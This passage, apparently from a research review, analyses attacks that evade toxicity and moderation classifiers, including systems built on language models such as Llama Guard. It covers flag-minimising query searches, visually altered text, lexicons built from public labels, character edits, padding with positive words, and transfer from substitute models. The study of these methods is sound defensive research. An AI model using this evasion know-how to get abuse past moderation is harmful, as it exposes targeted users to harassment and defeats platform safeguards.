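Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to avoid flags. Their method comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with plenty of eggs should start halfway up and keep halving the range. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which takes longer but breaks only that egg.

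The same is true of the 32-word comment. Halving takes five posts, and the classifier flags two or three of them on average. The attacker could instead post the first word, then the first two words, and so on until a flag appears. This takes about 16 posts on average and never more than 31, but draws at most one flag. Each post still reveals at most one bit, but the attacker gets most of the information from posts that stay up, which carry almost no penalty.

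For images, this kind of search cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but it required more queries overall. The new version of RayS cut flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and needed only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many total queries, which is clearly worthwhile if a flag is much worse for the attacker than an ordinary query. The new attacks that limit total change needed roughly 350 to 1,420 times as many queries.

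The redesigned OPT attack achieved the largest reduction in flags, 7.3-fold from 4,975 to 686, but increased unflagged queries about 352-fold, to nearly 1.7 million. If one flag counts as 1,000 unflagged queries, the attack's total is equivalent to about 2.4 million unflagged queries. That is less than half the total for the original OPT, but more than twice that for the ordinary HopSkipJump attack, which draws more flags but makes far fewer queries. The redesigned OPT has a lower total than HopSkipJump only if a flag counts as more than about 6,300 unflagged queries. That ratio is within the researchers' estimated range, so nobody can tell which attack is better for the attacker without knowing much more about the platform.

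They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images with 200 pictures. The redesigned RayS needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, compared with 225 queries and 172 flags for the original. At seven violations per account, an attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are calculated from the flags. No one was actually banned, because the detector is a service that expects to receive such images and doesn't punish anyone for submitting them.

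Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, objected that "even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert defenders". This seems right, and the formula misses it because it gives every flag the same weight. A platform that notices 79 near-identical violations from a dozen new accounts may well investigate them together, and the last few flags could then wipe out everything the attacker learned from the earlier ones.

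The opposite objection is that unflagged queries also use up accounts or time. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) give an example for X, assuming that an account survives ten violations and that the attacker opens a new account on reaching the daily posting limit. One of the redesigned attacks makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The 100 flags would use up 10 accounts, but the million unflagged posts would need about 400. An attacker who waited for the limit to reset each day could keep using the same accounts, though one account would need more than a year to make a million posts.

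Salmani and colleagues therefore built a framework that works for any cost ratio. The attacker divides the range according to the relative cost of a flag. If a flag costs the same as any other query, the attacker cuts the range in half. If it costs three times as much, the attacker tests a quarter of the range first, or 8 words out of 32. At 1,000 times the cost, the attacker would go through a comment one word at a time. When attacks choose a direction in which to alter the image, the framework also has them take more samples from the side of the boundary where flags are rare.

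This improved existing attacks by up to 40% in some settings. The gains were small when a flagged query counted as two or five ordinary queries, and much larger when it counted as 100 or 1,000. These experiments also used images. The method relies on moving gradually from an image that passes to one that doesn't, which isn't possible between two sentences. Salmani and colleagues expect their method to be difficult to adapt to language models because text is discrete.

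### Label-only attacks on text

Saxena's TextDecepter, from 2020, was an early attempt to attack text classifiers using labels alone. Saxena had toxic content in mind but tested the attack only on film reviews, trying to make classifiers mistake positive reviews for negative ones and vice versa. The attack replaces important words with synonyms. To measure progress without a score, Saxena assumes that each sentence pushes the classifier towards one label or the other and that these effects add up. A synonym that changes the label of one sentence, or of a few sentences together, therefore probably brings the whole review closer to being misclassified, even if its label stays the same.

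Reviews averaging 20 words took 107 to 190 queries, and reviews averaging 215 words took 1,230 to 1,918. Success rates ranged from 49% to 81%. Saxena defines success as the fall in the classifier's accuracy, but the published percentages are that fall divided by the original accuracy. For example, one classifier's accuracy dropped from 78% to 18.9%, which Saxena reports as 75.8% rather than 59.1 percentage points.

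The missing scores made TextDecepter less effective. Against one classifier of long reviews, it succeeded 64% of the time, while three attacks with more information about the model succeeded between 87% and nearly 100% of the time. TextDecepter also depended heavily on testing parts of the text. When Saxena kept only synonyms that changed the label of the whole review, a BERT classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 31% to 63% on long reviews and from 42% to 75% on short ones.

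This is a serious obstacle to using the method on a social network, because the attacker has to post part of an insulting comment to test it. Saxena doesn't report how many queries received the label the attack was trying to avoid. If half of the 107 queries did, as in the better image attacks, a 20-word comment would draw more than 50 flags and use up about eight accounts at seven violations each. The real share might be higher, because the search starts from a text with the unwanted label and many synonyms won't change that label. A stream of slightly different fragments from the same account would also look strange to anyone watching.

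### Three attempts against newer moderation systems

Yang and colleagues avoid most of this by giving the attacker far fewer attempts. Their attack changes how a harmful message looks on the page, so that people can still read it but automated moderation misses it. The attacker has an ordinary user account and no access to the moderation system's design, weights, training data or rules. They can see whether the system labels a text safe or unsafe, along with any confidence score it provides, but the attack uses only the label. They can also ask small groups of people whether the message is still readable.

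Because repeated submissions are risky, the researchers allowed one attempt in the main test and up to three in a second. They tested thirteen moderation systems in all, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft, and general-purpose language models used as moderators.

The single-attempt test covered ten of these systems and five kinds of harmful text, including hate, insults and threats of violence. Detection rates were between 45% and 100% before the text was altered, depending on the system and the category, and between 0% and 17% afterwards. Llama Guard 3, the larger ShieldGemma model and a service from Enkrypt AI caught none of the altered texts in any category. Perspective's detection rate for insults fell from 62% to 1.5%. Microsoft's service did best, catching 12% to 17%. With three attempts, the researchers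 report that detection rates were below 1% and that more than 86% of human readers recognized the altered text.

Three well-known earlier attacks, which edit letters or words, did much worse on the same material, evading the thirteen systems between 5% and 63% of the time. Some moderation systems have evidently become quite resistant to misspellings but still detect almost no changes in appearance. Results for language models can become outdated quickly. GPT-4o, one of the moderators tested, came out in 2024, and a newer model that processes an image of the post might do better.

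These attempts went to moderation services and models, so the experiment doesn't show how often the messages would have stayed up on a social network. The human readers also knew they were looking for harmful content. A reader who recognizes an insult can report it, so the people the attacker most wants to reach are also the most likely to get it removed later.

The small budget is also slightly misleading because it leaves out the preparation. Yang and colleagues first surveyed 370 people to find alterations that remained readable, then tried the best ones on each system. The survey took time and money but produced no flags. It was needed only once, and the same small set of alterations then worked against systems from many companies.

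An attacker making one attempt per message would send about 42 messages on average before collecting seven flags, even against the service and category with the highest detection rate, 17%. The image attacks in the table, by contrast, would collect hundreds or thousands of flags for a single success. The comparison is unfair to the image attacks because they look for the smallest possible change, while Yang and colleagues only need readers to understand the message. However, someone who wants to insult people probably only needs that too.

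### Why flags push attackers offline

If each flag puts an account at risk and reveals little, the attacker has good reason to test drafts on a substitute classifier instead. The substitute can reject a thousand drafts without endangering any account.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes an attacker who never queries the target and sees neither its labels nor its training data. The attacker uses a substitute model trained on a different dataset to produce one altered sentence, and has one attempt to get it past the target. An ordinary user who has a public corpus and doesn't want to lose an account faces similar conditions.

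Debenedetti and colleagues describe attacks that transfer from a substitute model as perfectly stealthy but less successful, because they aren't built for the particular target. The researchers count no flagged queries for these attacks, which is correct for the preparation. On a social network, though, the attacker eventually has to post the result, and the classifier may flag it.

Even so, a transfer attack doesn't have to work often to draw fewer flags. If one altered message in ten gets through, the attacker can expect nine flags for each success. The redesigned attack on the commercial image detector needed 79 flags, which a transfer attack would match with a success rate of 1 in 80. This assumes that each message has an independent chance of getting through. In practice, messages with the same kind of edit may all fail together, and an attacker who needs one particular message to get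 through can't move on to the next.

Training the substitute on the target's own decisions might bring it closer to the target, but the attacker would again have to trigger some flags. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this training needs examples that the target flags as well as examples that it accepts. With public labels, the attacker avoids these flags because other people have already supplied the toxic examples.

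An attacker who works offline can still use flagging signals sparingly. They might prepare two promising versions of a message, post one, and try the other only if the first is removed. They learn far more from this test than from posting a random guess, because either version could plausibly work. But they have to decide how long a post must stay up before they assume it has evaded the classifier.

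## Building a substitute from public labels: the 2019 experiment

Kurita and colleagues used a simple classifier to choose which words in toxic comments to disguise or dilute, then counted how many of the altered comments four other classifiers still flagged. On a set of Wikipedia comments, the share flagged fell from about 91% to about 60% for the strongest classifier and from 82% to 34% for the weakest.

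### Where the comments came from

The attacker's data came from the Jigsaw 2019 corpus. The researchers trained and tested the target classifiers on two smaller corpora, Jigsaw 2018 and OffensEval 2019, which they did not use to train the attacker's classifier.

| Corpus | Source of the text | Use in the experiment | Comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw 2019 | News sites | Attacker's labels | About 1.8 million | 5.9% or 8% |
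| Jigsaw 2018 | Wikipedia talk pages | Training and testing the targets | 159,000 for training, 64,000 for testing | 9.5% |
| OffensEval 2019 | Twitter | Training and testing the targets | 13,240 for training, 860 for testing | 33% |

Kurita and colleagues list Jigsaw 2019 as Wikipedia comments, which appears to be a mistake. According to Jigsaw, the comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, and only the 2018 dataset came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* says the Civil Comments posts appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017.

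The source matters because if both corpora came from Wikipedia, the same comment could appear in the attacker's data and in the test set, making the attack look more effective than it was. The researchers say they removed any shared examples, but there were probably few or none, since one corpus came from news sites and the other from Wikipedia. The experiment is more realistic than the paper's description suggests, because the attacker learned from comments on news articles and then attacked classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia editors and Twitter users.

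The two datasets' labels were more alike than their texts. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), Jigsaw's paper on the 2019 corpus, says that raters followed the guidelines published for Perspective. Jigsaw also had crowd workers rate the 2018 comments for toxicity. The attacker's definition of toxicity was therefore close to the Wikipedia classifiers' definition. An attacker is unlikely to get such a close match against a platform with its own definitions.

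OffensEval is a harder test in this respect. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) define an offensive tweet as one with an insult, a threat or any swearing, even if aimed at nobody. They found tweets by searching for phrases that often appear in offensive messages, and half of the corpus came from political keywords. The test set has only 240 offensive tweets, so each one changes recall by about 0.4 percentage points.

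The paper also gives two figures for the toxic share of Jigsaw 2019, 5.9% and 7.99%. Borkan and colleagues give 8.00%, which supports the higher figure. The gap is roughly 39,000 comments and might come from those on which the raters split evenly. The difference could change the weights of some words, but it seems unlikely to change which words rank highest.

### From labels to a toxic lexicon

The attacker's classifier was a logistic regression on a "bag of words". It treats a comment as a collection of words and ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look the same to it. Each word has a weight, and the classifier adds up the weights of the words it finds:

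z = b + w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + … + w_n × x_n

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the simplest version, x_1 is 1 if the first word in the vocabulary appears in the comment and 0 if it doesn't, and w_1 is that word's weight. The baseline b sets the probability for a comment that contains no vocabulary words. The second formula converts the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts b and the weights so that the probabilities fit the human labels as closely as possible.

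We can work out the answer for a single word by hand. Suppose a corpus has 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones, and the placeholder insult "blorp" appears in 60 of each.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Odds of being toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "blorp" | 60 | 60 | 60 to 60, or 1 |
| Without "blorp" | 40 | 840 | 40 to 840, or 1/21 |

The odds that a comment is toxic are 21 times as high when it contains "blorp". The word's weight is the natural logarithm of this odds ratio, ln 21, or about 3.04. The baseline is −3.04. For a comment with "blorp", z is 0 and the probability is 50%, which matches 60 toxic comments out of 120. For a comment without it, z is −3.04 and the probability is 4.5%, which matches 40 out of 880.

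Kurita and colleagues ranked the words in the news comments by weight and used the 50,000 most strongly associated with toxicity as their toxic lexicon. They treated every other word as harmless.

### Association without meaning

A weight shows only that a word turns up more often in toxic comments, which can happen for many reasons. Suppose the name of a social group appears in 10 of the 100 toxic comments and 30 of the 900 harmless ones. The odds of toxicity are 10 to 30 with the name and 90 to 870 without it, so the odds ratio is 3.22. If the name is the only word in the model, its weight is 1.17. The classifier counts this harmless name as evidence of toxicity because people often insult the group.

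This happens in real corpora. In Jigsaw 2019, Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning gay people and 21% of those mentioning transgender people.

Logistic regression can correct some of these mistakes because it fits all the weights together. Suppose the group name appears with "blorp" in 9 toxic and 9 harmless comments, and without it in 1 toxic and 21 harmless comments. The totals are still 10 toxic and 30 harmless. But whether or not comments name the group, half of those with "blorp" are toxic, compared with 4.5% of those without it. A model with both words would therefore give "blorp" a weight of 3.04 and the group name a weight of zero. This correction depends on the model including another word that predicts the toxicity. If people attack the group in many different ways, with few words in common, the name keeps some of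 its weight.

A misleading association can still help an attacker if the target has learned the same one, because disguising the group's name will then lower the score it gives, even though the name is harmless. The first version of Perspective would have been a suitable target. Borkan and colleagues tested it on simple template sentences, comparing harmless ones that contained one common word for gay people with toxic ones that didn't. The harmless sentence scored higher about 57% of the time. After Jigsaw added more harmless examples to the training data, this fell to about 9%, so an attacker would have gained much less by disguising that word.

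### What the lexicon contained

Kurita and colleagues publish the list's first 100 entries, which are mostly insults and swear words, with a few milder terms such as "silly" and "garbage".

Four of the 100 are swear words with some letters already replaced by asterisks. This suggests that some commenters disguised toxic words, although Kurita and colleagues argue that they had no incentive to, because no toxicity filter was in place. Hugging Face notes that the original archive included civility labels from the commenters themselves, so at least some users knew that others were judging their civility.

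Much of the rest of the list must be ordinary vocabulary, because English has far fewer than 50,000 insults. In the paper's examples of altered comments, the program misspells "whose", "needs", "nothing" and "professor" as well as the insults. Some of these words may have been given small positive weights by chance.

The list was long but left out some obvious insults. Kurita and colleagues noticed this when they asked why the altered comments hadn't completely fooled their logistic regression target. They suggest that using a larger corpus or adding words by hand would strengthen the attack. The gaps may exist because a strong insult can be rare on news sites, giving a model few examples to learn from.

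Leaving an insult off the list weakens the attack, because the program doesn't alter that insult and may also copy it into the distractor text, which can include any word not on the list. In one published example, the program adds three copies of a mild insult that the original writer had misspelled.

A different model might have produced a better list. *All You Need is "Leet"* first used HateSonar, an open-source logistic regression model, to find the worst word in each tweet, but the model's rankings didn't match the researchers' judgment. The paper then ranked the words with Perspective instead and used those rankings to attack HateSonar.

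### Two families of edit

The program first made character edits to the words on the list. For each word, it chose one of three edits at random: shuffling the inner letters, replacing some letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets, or swapping the word for a similarly spelled one, which looks like an ordinary misspelling.

The program also added distractor text by copying runs of unlisted words to the end of the comment. With both kinds of edit, "you are a blorp and the train was late" might become "you are a bolrp and the train was late and the train was late". Kurita and colleagues had ten people rate altered and unaltered comments, and found no statistically significant loss of toxicity.

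A character edit can remove the evidence altogether, because a word-based model may not recognize "bolrp". Distractor text leaves "blorp" in place and relies on the classifier giving it less weight in a longer comment.

How well that works depends on how the classifier combines the words in a comment. Suppose "blorp" contributes 1 to the evidence and every other word 0. The average for "you are a blorp" is 0.25, and four more harmless words lower it to 0.125. But the highest value is still 1, so a classifier that uses the maximum isn't affected. Two of the four targets used both the average and the maximum, along with a third method that learns which words to emphasize. In a bag-of-words model that records only whether each word is present, repeating a harmless word has no effect.

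### How far recall fell

The four targets differ in how they handle an unfamiliar spelling. The logistic regression classifier can't use a word it has never seen. The second target uses fastText, which represents a word partly by the short strings of letters in it, so a misspelling may keep some of the original's meaning. ELMo builds its representation of a word from its characters and then uses the surrounding words. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces and also uses context.

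Kurita and colleagues trained each target separately on the two test corpora and applied character edits and distractor text together. The table shows recall before and after the attack, with the change as a percentage of the original recall.

| Target | Jigsaw 2018 before | After | Change | OffensEval 2019 before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | −58% | 0.621 | 0.246 | −60% |
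| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | −46% | 0.633 | 0.350 | −45% |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | −36% | 0.596 | 0.350 | −41% |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 or 0.604 | −35% or −34% | 0.721 | 0.342 | −53% |

The paper gives two figures for BERT on the altered Wikipedia comments, 0.597 in the summary and 0.604 in the detailed results. The detailed results also give 0.597 for a model the researchers built as a defence, so they may have copied the wrong number into the summary. The difference is only about 40 toxic comments if toxic comments are as common in the test set as in the whole corpus.

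The attack success rate against BERT was therefore about 40% on the Wikipedia comments and 66% on the tweets. These figures include the 9% of toxic Wikipedia comments and 28% of offensive tweets that BERT would have missed anyway.

BERT had a recall of 0.914 on the unaltered Wikipedia test comments, but its F1 of 0.685 implies that only about 55% of its flags were correct. Kurita and colleagues set each threshold to maximize F1 on the training data. A platform that removed posts automatically would probably want a stricter threshold, which would lower recall even before anyone altered their comments.

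The edits hurt BERT's ranking of comments less than its decisions. Given one toxic and one harmless comment chosen at random, BERT gave the toxic one the higher score 97% of the time before the edits and 90% afterwards. Many of the altered comments must still have scored higher than most harmless ones, even though they had fallen below the threshold. A platform could catch some of them by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless comments, and nearly half of BERT's original flags were already wrong.

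On Twitter, the differences between the neural networks after the attack were too small to matter. The fastText and ELMo classifiers each caught 84 of the 240 offensive tweets, and BERT caught 82. BERT's recall fell by the largest percentage of the three, mainly because it started highest.

The word list from news comments still worked to some extent on tweets, even though Gröndahl and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers did badly on corpora other than their own. F1 scores were between 0.70 and 0.86 on a classifier's own corpus and between 0.11 and 0.51 on the others. A word list may carry over better because it only has to include the words that matter most, while a classifier has to label whole tweets by someone else's definition of hateful. With 50,000 entries, though, the list will include many of those words simply because of its size.

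### Disguising words and adding words

Kurita and colleagues also tested the two families of edit separately against BERT, and character edits did nearly all the damage.

| Edits | BERT's recall on Jigsaw 2018 | Change | BERT's recall on OffensEval 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | | 0.721 | |
| Distractor text only | 0.882 | −4% | 0.650 | −10% |
| Character edits only | 0.608 | −33% | 0.313 | −57% |
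| Both | 0.597 or 0.604 | −35% or −34% | 0.342 | −53% |

Once the program had disguised the listed words, adding distractor text made little difference on Wikipedia. On Twitter, BERT caught slightly more tweets with both kinds of edit than with character edits alone, 82 compared with 75. This difference could easily be chance, since the program chooses its edits at random, but it gives no reason to think the distractor text helped.

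These distractors were a weak version of the idea because they only repeated words already in the comment. The logistic regression also gave negative weights to words that were more common in harmless comments. Adding those words would have given a classifier evidence against toxicity, but Kurita and colleagues didn't use the negative weights.

In *No offence, Bert*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) left the hostile message unchanged and added positive words or sentences before or after it. They took the words from a public dictionary that rates how positive each word is, so they needed neither toxicity labels nor access to the target classifier.

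Their headline results look much stronger than those of the 2019 experiment. They tried the attack on 14 English-language models with the phrase "I hate you", or a slightly ruder version if a model scored the first one below 0.5. Adding nine positive words brought almost every model's score below 0.5. One BERT model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.30, and just three words lowered the score of another model, ELECTRA, from 0.90 to 0.06. One model needed 23 words, and another still gave a high score after 252.

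The attack also worked in other languages, again on very short phrases. With nine added words, scores from versions of Detoxify fell from 0.94 to 0.24 in Spanish, from 0.98 to 0.35 in Portuguese and from 0.97 to 0.41 in Russian. In Turkish the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.62, still above the usual threshold.

However, a three-word phrase is easy to dilute, because nine extra words make up three-quarters of the resulting text. The median comment in a Wikipedia corpus that Gröndahl and colleagues measured had 42 words, so an attacker would have to add 126 words to reach the same proportion, and readers would probably notice.

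Berezin and colleagues also attacked a smaller version of BERT on a full corpus of Jigsaw comments. Adding 50 positive words had little effect, lowering F1 only from 0.80 to 0.79. Adding 15 positive sentences lowered it to 0.44, but this attack requires adding a lot of text to each insult.

Results were mixed for the services that websites used. Perspective's score fell only from 0.90 with one added word to 0.85 with 16, so a site with Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would have flagged every version. This barely supports Berezin and colleagues' description of Perspective as vulnerable. Of two OpenAI moderation models, one fell from 0.64 to 0.27 over the same range and the other from 0.95 to 0.72.

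The corpus results from 2019 and 2023 therefore agree fairly well. Adding a moderate number of harmless words has little effect on a BERT-type classifier when comments are of realistic length, but adding a large amount of fluent, positive text can seriously impair it. The older classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked were much easier to evade this way.

### Would random misspellings have worked?

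In the 2019 experiment, Kurita and colleagues didn't test the effect of editing the same number of randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from choosing toxic words and how much came from misspellings in general. This matters more because the lexicon was so long. If the program altered a third of the words in a comment, it might have changed the insult by chance, even without the labels.

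Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues made this comparison for news, reviews and spam in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). Their attacker could see the target's scores and used them to find the most important words. Against a word-based network, random edits lowered accuracy by 6.8% on average across eight datasets, while the best method of choosing words lowered it by 68%. Against a network that reads characters, the figures were 11% and 49%.

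The result for news articles is hard to believe. The articles averaged about 41 words, and the program could edit up to 30 words in each. Thirty random edits should hit most of the important words, yet they lowered accuracy by only 1.3%, compared with 76% for the best method. The longer texts provide a fairer test. On one set of Yelp reviews, which averaged 130 words, random edits lowered accuracy by 0.6% and chosen edits by 64%. Random edits did much more damage to spam detection, lowering accuracy by 30%, so random and chosen edits need to be compared separately for toxicity.

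Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, come closest to doing that. They replaced random characters in the Jigsaw 2018 comments with similar-looking ones, without trying to find the toxic words. Of the four language tasks they tested, toxicity detection was affected least. Its performance fell by 30% only when they replaced nine characters in ten. When they replaced one in ten, 24% of toxic comments got a lower score, though not necessarily low enough to fall below a threshold.

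Examples from Eger and colleagues suggest that the choice of which word to alter matters a great deal. The researchers added up a classifier's scores for six kinds of toxicity, for a total between 0 and 6. Altering the insult in one comment lowered the total from 3.29 to 0.11. Altering the word "he" in a similar comment changed the total only slightly, from 3.26 to 3.39.

They also compiled a list of 20 offensive words by hand. In 55% of the comments whose score fell, the program had altered at least one of these words. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the program altered the same words in comments whose score didn't fall. Still, these results and those of Gao and colleagues make it likely that choosing toxic words helped in the 2019 experiment, though they don't show by how much.

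### Labels or common sense?

Even if word choice matters, an attacker who can recognize an insult may not need 1.8 million labelled comments to choose the words. A short list written by hand would therefore have been a second useful comparison, especially since the lexicon missed some words that a person would have included immediately.

In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) started with 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and used Perspective to score every word in them, which produced a list of 23 toxic terms. They then generated 1,000 disguised versions of each comment at each of two levels of distortion. The average score fell to about 0.5 or below for 18 of the 24 comments at the milder level and for 22 at the stronger one.

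The comparison favours the short list, because the researchers drew it from the same comments they attacked and could see Perspective's scores. The list also shared the lexicon's weakness, since it included "nationalists", a political description that many people would use without meaning to insult anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker needs far fewer than the lexicon's 50,000 words for any one comment.

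Public labels are probably most useful to someone who wants to alter thousands of comments automatically, or who doesn't know the language well. For a single insult in the attacker's own language, common sense may work just as well, and the 2019 experiment doesn't rule that out.

The experiment used no flagging signals, although Zampieri and colleagues had used one to collect the OffensEval tweets. One of their searches returned only tweets that Twitter had marked as unsafe, and annotators labelled 59% of these as offensive.

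An attacker could have treated those marks as extra labels, but they would have been noisy. About 41% of the marked tweets weren't offensive by the annotators' definition, and the search doesn't show which words were responsible. The million or more news comments, each labeled by human raters, were a much richer source.

The recall figures are also dated. All four targets were ordinary research classifiers in 2019, and Yang and colleagues tested newer moderation systems and found that some have become quite resistant to misspellings.

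In another respect, the experiment may underestimate the attacker. Kurita and colleagues used their substitute only to choose words, not to score the altered comments. The program made one random set of edits to each comment and sent the result to the target, even if the substitute would still have flagged it. A real attacker could keep trying new versions until the substitute no longer flagged one.

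## Attacks that carry over from a substitute to an unseen classifier

In published tests on toxic text, edits that fool the substitute often fool the target too, though much less reliably. In the best-known test on a real service, researchers altered toxic comments to fool their own classifier, and Perspective stopped rating 42% of them as toxic.

### Why one edit can fool two classifiers

Two classifiers trained on similar labels give weight to many of the same words. Most people who rate comments will agree that "blorp" is an insult, so a model trained on almost anyone's ratings will learn to treat it as evidence of toxicity. Hiding the word removes that evidence from all of these models, even if their developers never shared data.

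Suppose the substitute and the target are both logistic regressions like the one Kurita's group used, with a threshold of 0.5 and these weights:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Target | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −1.0 |

A comment that contains A and B has a total of 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 1.7 on the substitute, for a score of 0.85. Its total on the target is 1.0, for a score of 0.73, so both models flag it. The attacker then misspells A in a way that neither model recognizes. The totals fall to −0.3 on the substitute and −0.6 on the target, and the scores fall to 0.43 and 0.35, so neither model flags the comment.

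The same edit fails if the comment also contains C. After the attacker hides A, the substitute's score is 0.45, so the attacker stops and posts the comment. But the target's score is 0.62, and the platform flags it.

| What the classifier can read | Substitute's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| B only (A hidden) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| B and C (A hidden) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
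| C only (A and B hidden) | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The attacker was right to hide A first, since it has the largest weight in both models, but should also have hidden C, which would have lowered the target's score to 0.35. However, C has so little weight in the substitute that the attacker has no reason to hide it. A more cautious attacker who hides both A and B lowers the substitute's score to 0.20, but the target still flags the comment at 0.52.

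### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack survives the move from one model to another. It uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a classifier's answer is. An attacker wants to raise the target's loss but can only see the substitute's gradient, so they change the input in whatever direction raises the substitute's loss fastest. For small changes, the effect on the target is roughly:

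increase in the target's loss = ε × S × R

Here ε is the size of the change, and S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack does as much damage as a white-box attack of the same size when the gradients point the same way (R = 1), and has no effect on the target when they are at right angles (R = 0).

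For logistic regression, the gradient lies along the same line as the list of word weights, so R is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For the substitute and target above:

R = (2.0 × 1.6 + 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.1) / (2.33 × 1.98) = 0.82

Treated as vectors, the two lists have lengths 2.33 and 1.98, and the angle between them is about 35 degrees. A small change along the substitute's gradient would therefore be 82% as effective against the target as a white-box attack.

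This figure is less informative for text than for images, because an attacker must either disguise a word completely or leave it alone, and only the words in that particular comment matter. The same two models, with an alignment of 0.82, produced one successful transfer and one failure. An attacker also can't calculate R in advance, since that would require the target's gradient.

Demontis and colleagues find that transfer also depends on how much the substitute's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the substitute's training data that the target doesn't share. Simpler models vary less between samples, and they generally made better substitutes in tests on handwritten digits and Android malware. This somewhat supports Kurita's group's choice of a plain logistic regression.

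The malware test is closer to text than the digit test, because apps are represented by which features are present, much as a bag of words represents a comment. In the digit test, the substitute and the target learned from separate samples of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the target. Cutting the substitute's sample to a fifth of its size made little difference. But in both tests the attacker's data came from the same collection as the target's, which an ordinary user facing a platform's private classifier can't be sure of.

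### When the attacker's data and model don't match

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested how well attacks transfer when the attacker's classifier differs from the target. The researchers trained 72 image classifiers on pictures from two search engines, using three network designs and several mixtures of common and rare classes. Attacks transferred less well when the attacker's data source, network design or class mixture differed from the target's, and most nearly failed when the designs differed. Alecci and colleagues name hate speech as a task where researchers build their datasets in very different ways, so transfer may not be guaranteed.

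They found it easier to make a member of the rarer class look like the common one than the reverse. This is encouraging for evaders because toxic comments are the rarer class in most corpora.

They also dispute the advice to use simple substitutes, but their evidence is weak. They compared the complexity of three network designs by counting parameters, although Demontis and colleagues had warned that complexity is only comparable between models trained with the same algorithm.

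A difference in design between the substitute and the target may matter less for text than for images. Attacks on images usually add faint noise, which can depend on the peculiarities of one network, whereas hiding an insult removes evidence that any toxicity classifier would use. Even attacks that only add words can transfer between designs. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases built to mislead an older type of network about film reviews also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

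### From public comments to Perspective

*White-to-Black* trained its own toxicity classifier on Jigsaw's 2018 corpus of Wikipedia comments. Its white-box attack changed one character at a time until a comment's score fell below 0.15. DistFlip, a network trained to imitate this attack, doesn't need to calculate gradients.

For the transfer test, the researchers used DistFlip to alter 136 toxic comments until their own classifier scored each one below 0.5. DistFlip changed five characters per comment on average. The researchers sent the comments to Perspective only after making these changes. Perspective's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost their toxic label.

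The 42% depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. They counted a score above 0.7 as toxic, a score below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain, so some of the attacks counted as successes only moved a comment from toxic to uncertain. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed fewer of the altered comments, and one with Coral's default of 0.8 would have missed more.

All 136 altered comments had fooled the researchers' own classifier, so more than half of the attacks failed to transfer to Perspective. The attack may still work well enough for someone who posts a lot. If each post independently has a 42% chance of getting through, the attacker can expect about 1.4 flagged posts for each one that does.

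The substitute matched the target unusually well because Jigsaw had released the labelled comments and also ran Perspective. But the researchers stopped editing each comment as soon as their own classifier's score fell below 0.5. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks that fool the substitute by a wide margin tend to transfer better, so more editing might have raised the success rate, though it could also have made the comments harder to read.

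### Four substitutes against five targets

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested many pairs of classifiers, which shows how much the choice of substitute matters. They used Perspective and three research systems from the OffensEval 2019 competition as both substitutes and targets. Two of the research systems, NULI and vradivchev, are based on BERT, and the third, MIDAS, combines three other neural networks. The fifth target flags any tweet that contains a word from a list of offensive words.

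The attack deletes words to find the one that most affects the substitute's score, then tries up to 20 replacements that people use in similar contexts. If the substitute still flags the tweet, the attack keeps the best replacement and moves on to the next word.

The table shows the percentage of the 240 offensive test tweets that each target flagged. Rusert and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is the same as recall because it covers only offensive tweets. The replacements here came from an off-the-shelf collection of word similarities.

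| Substitute | NULI | vradivchev | MIDAS | Perspective | Word list |
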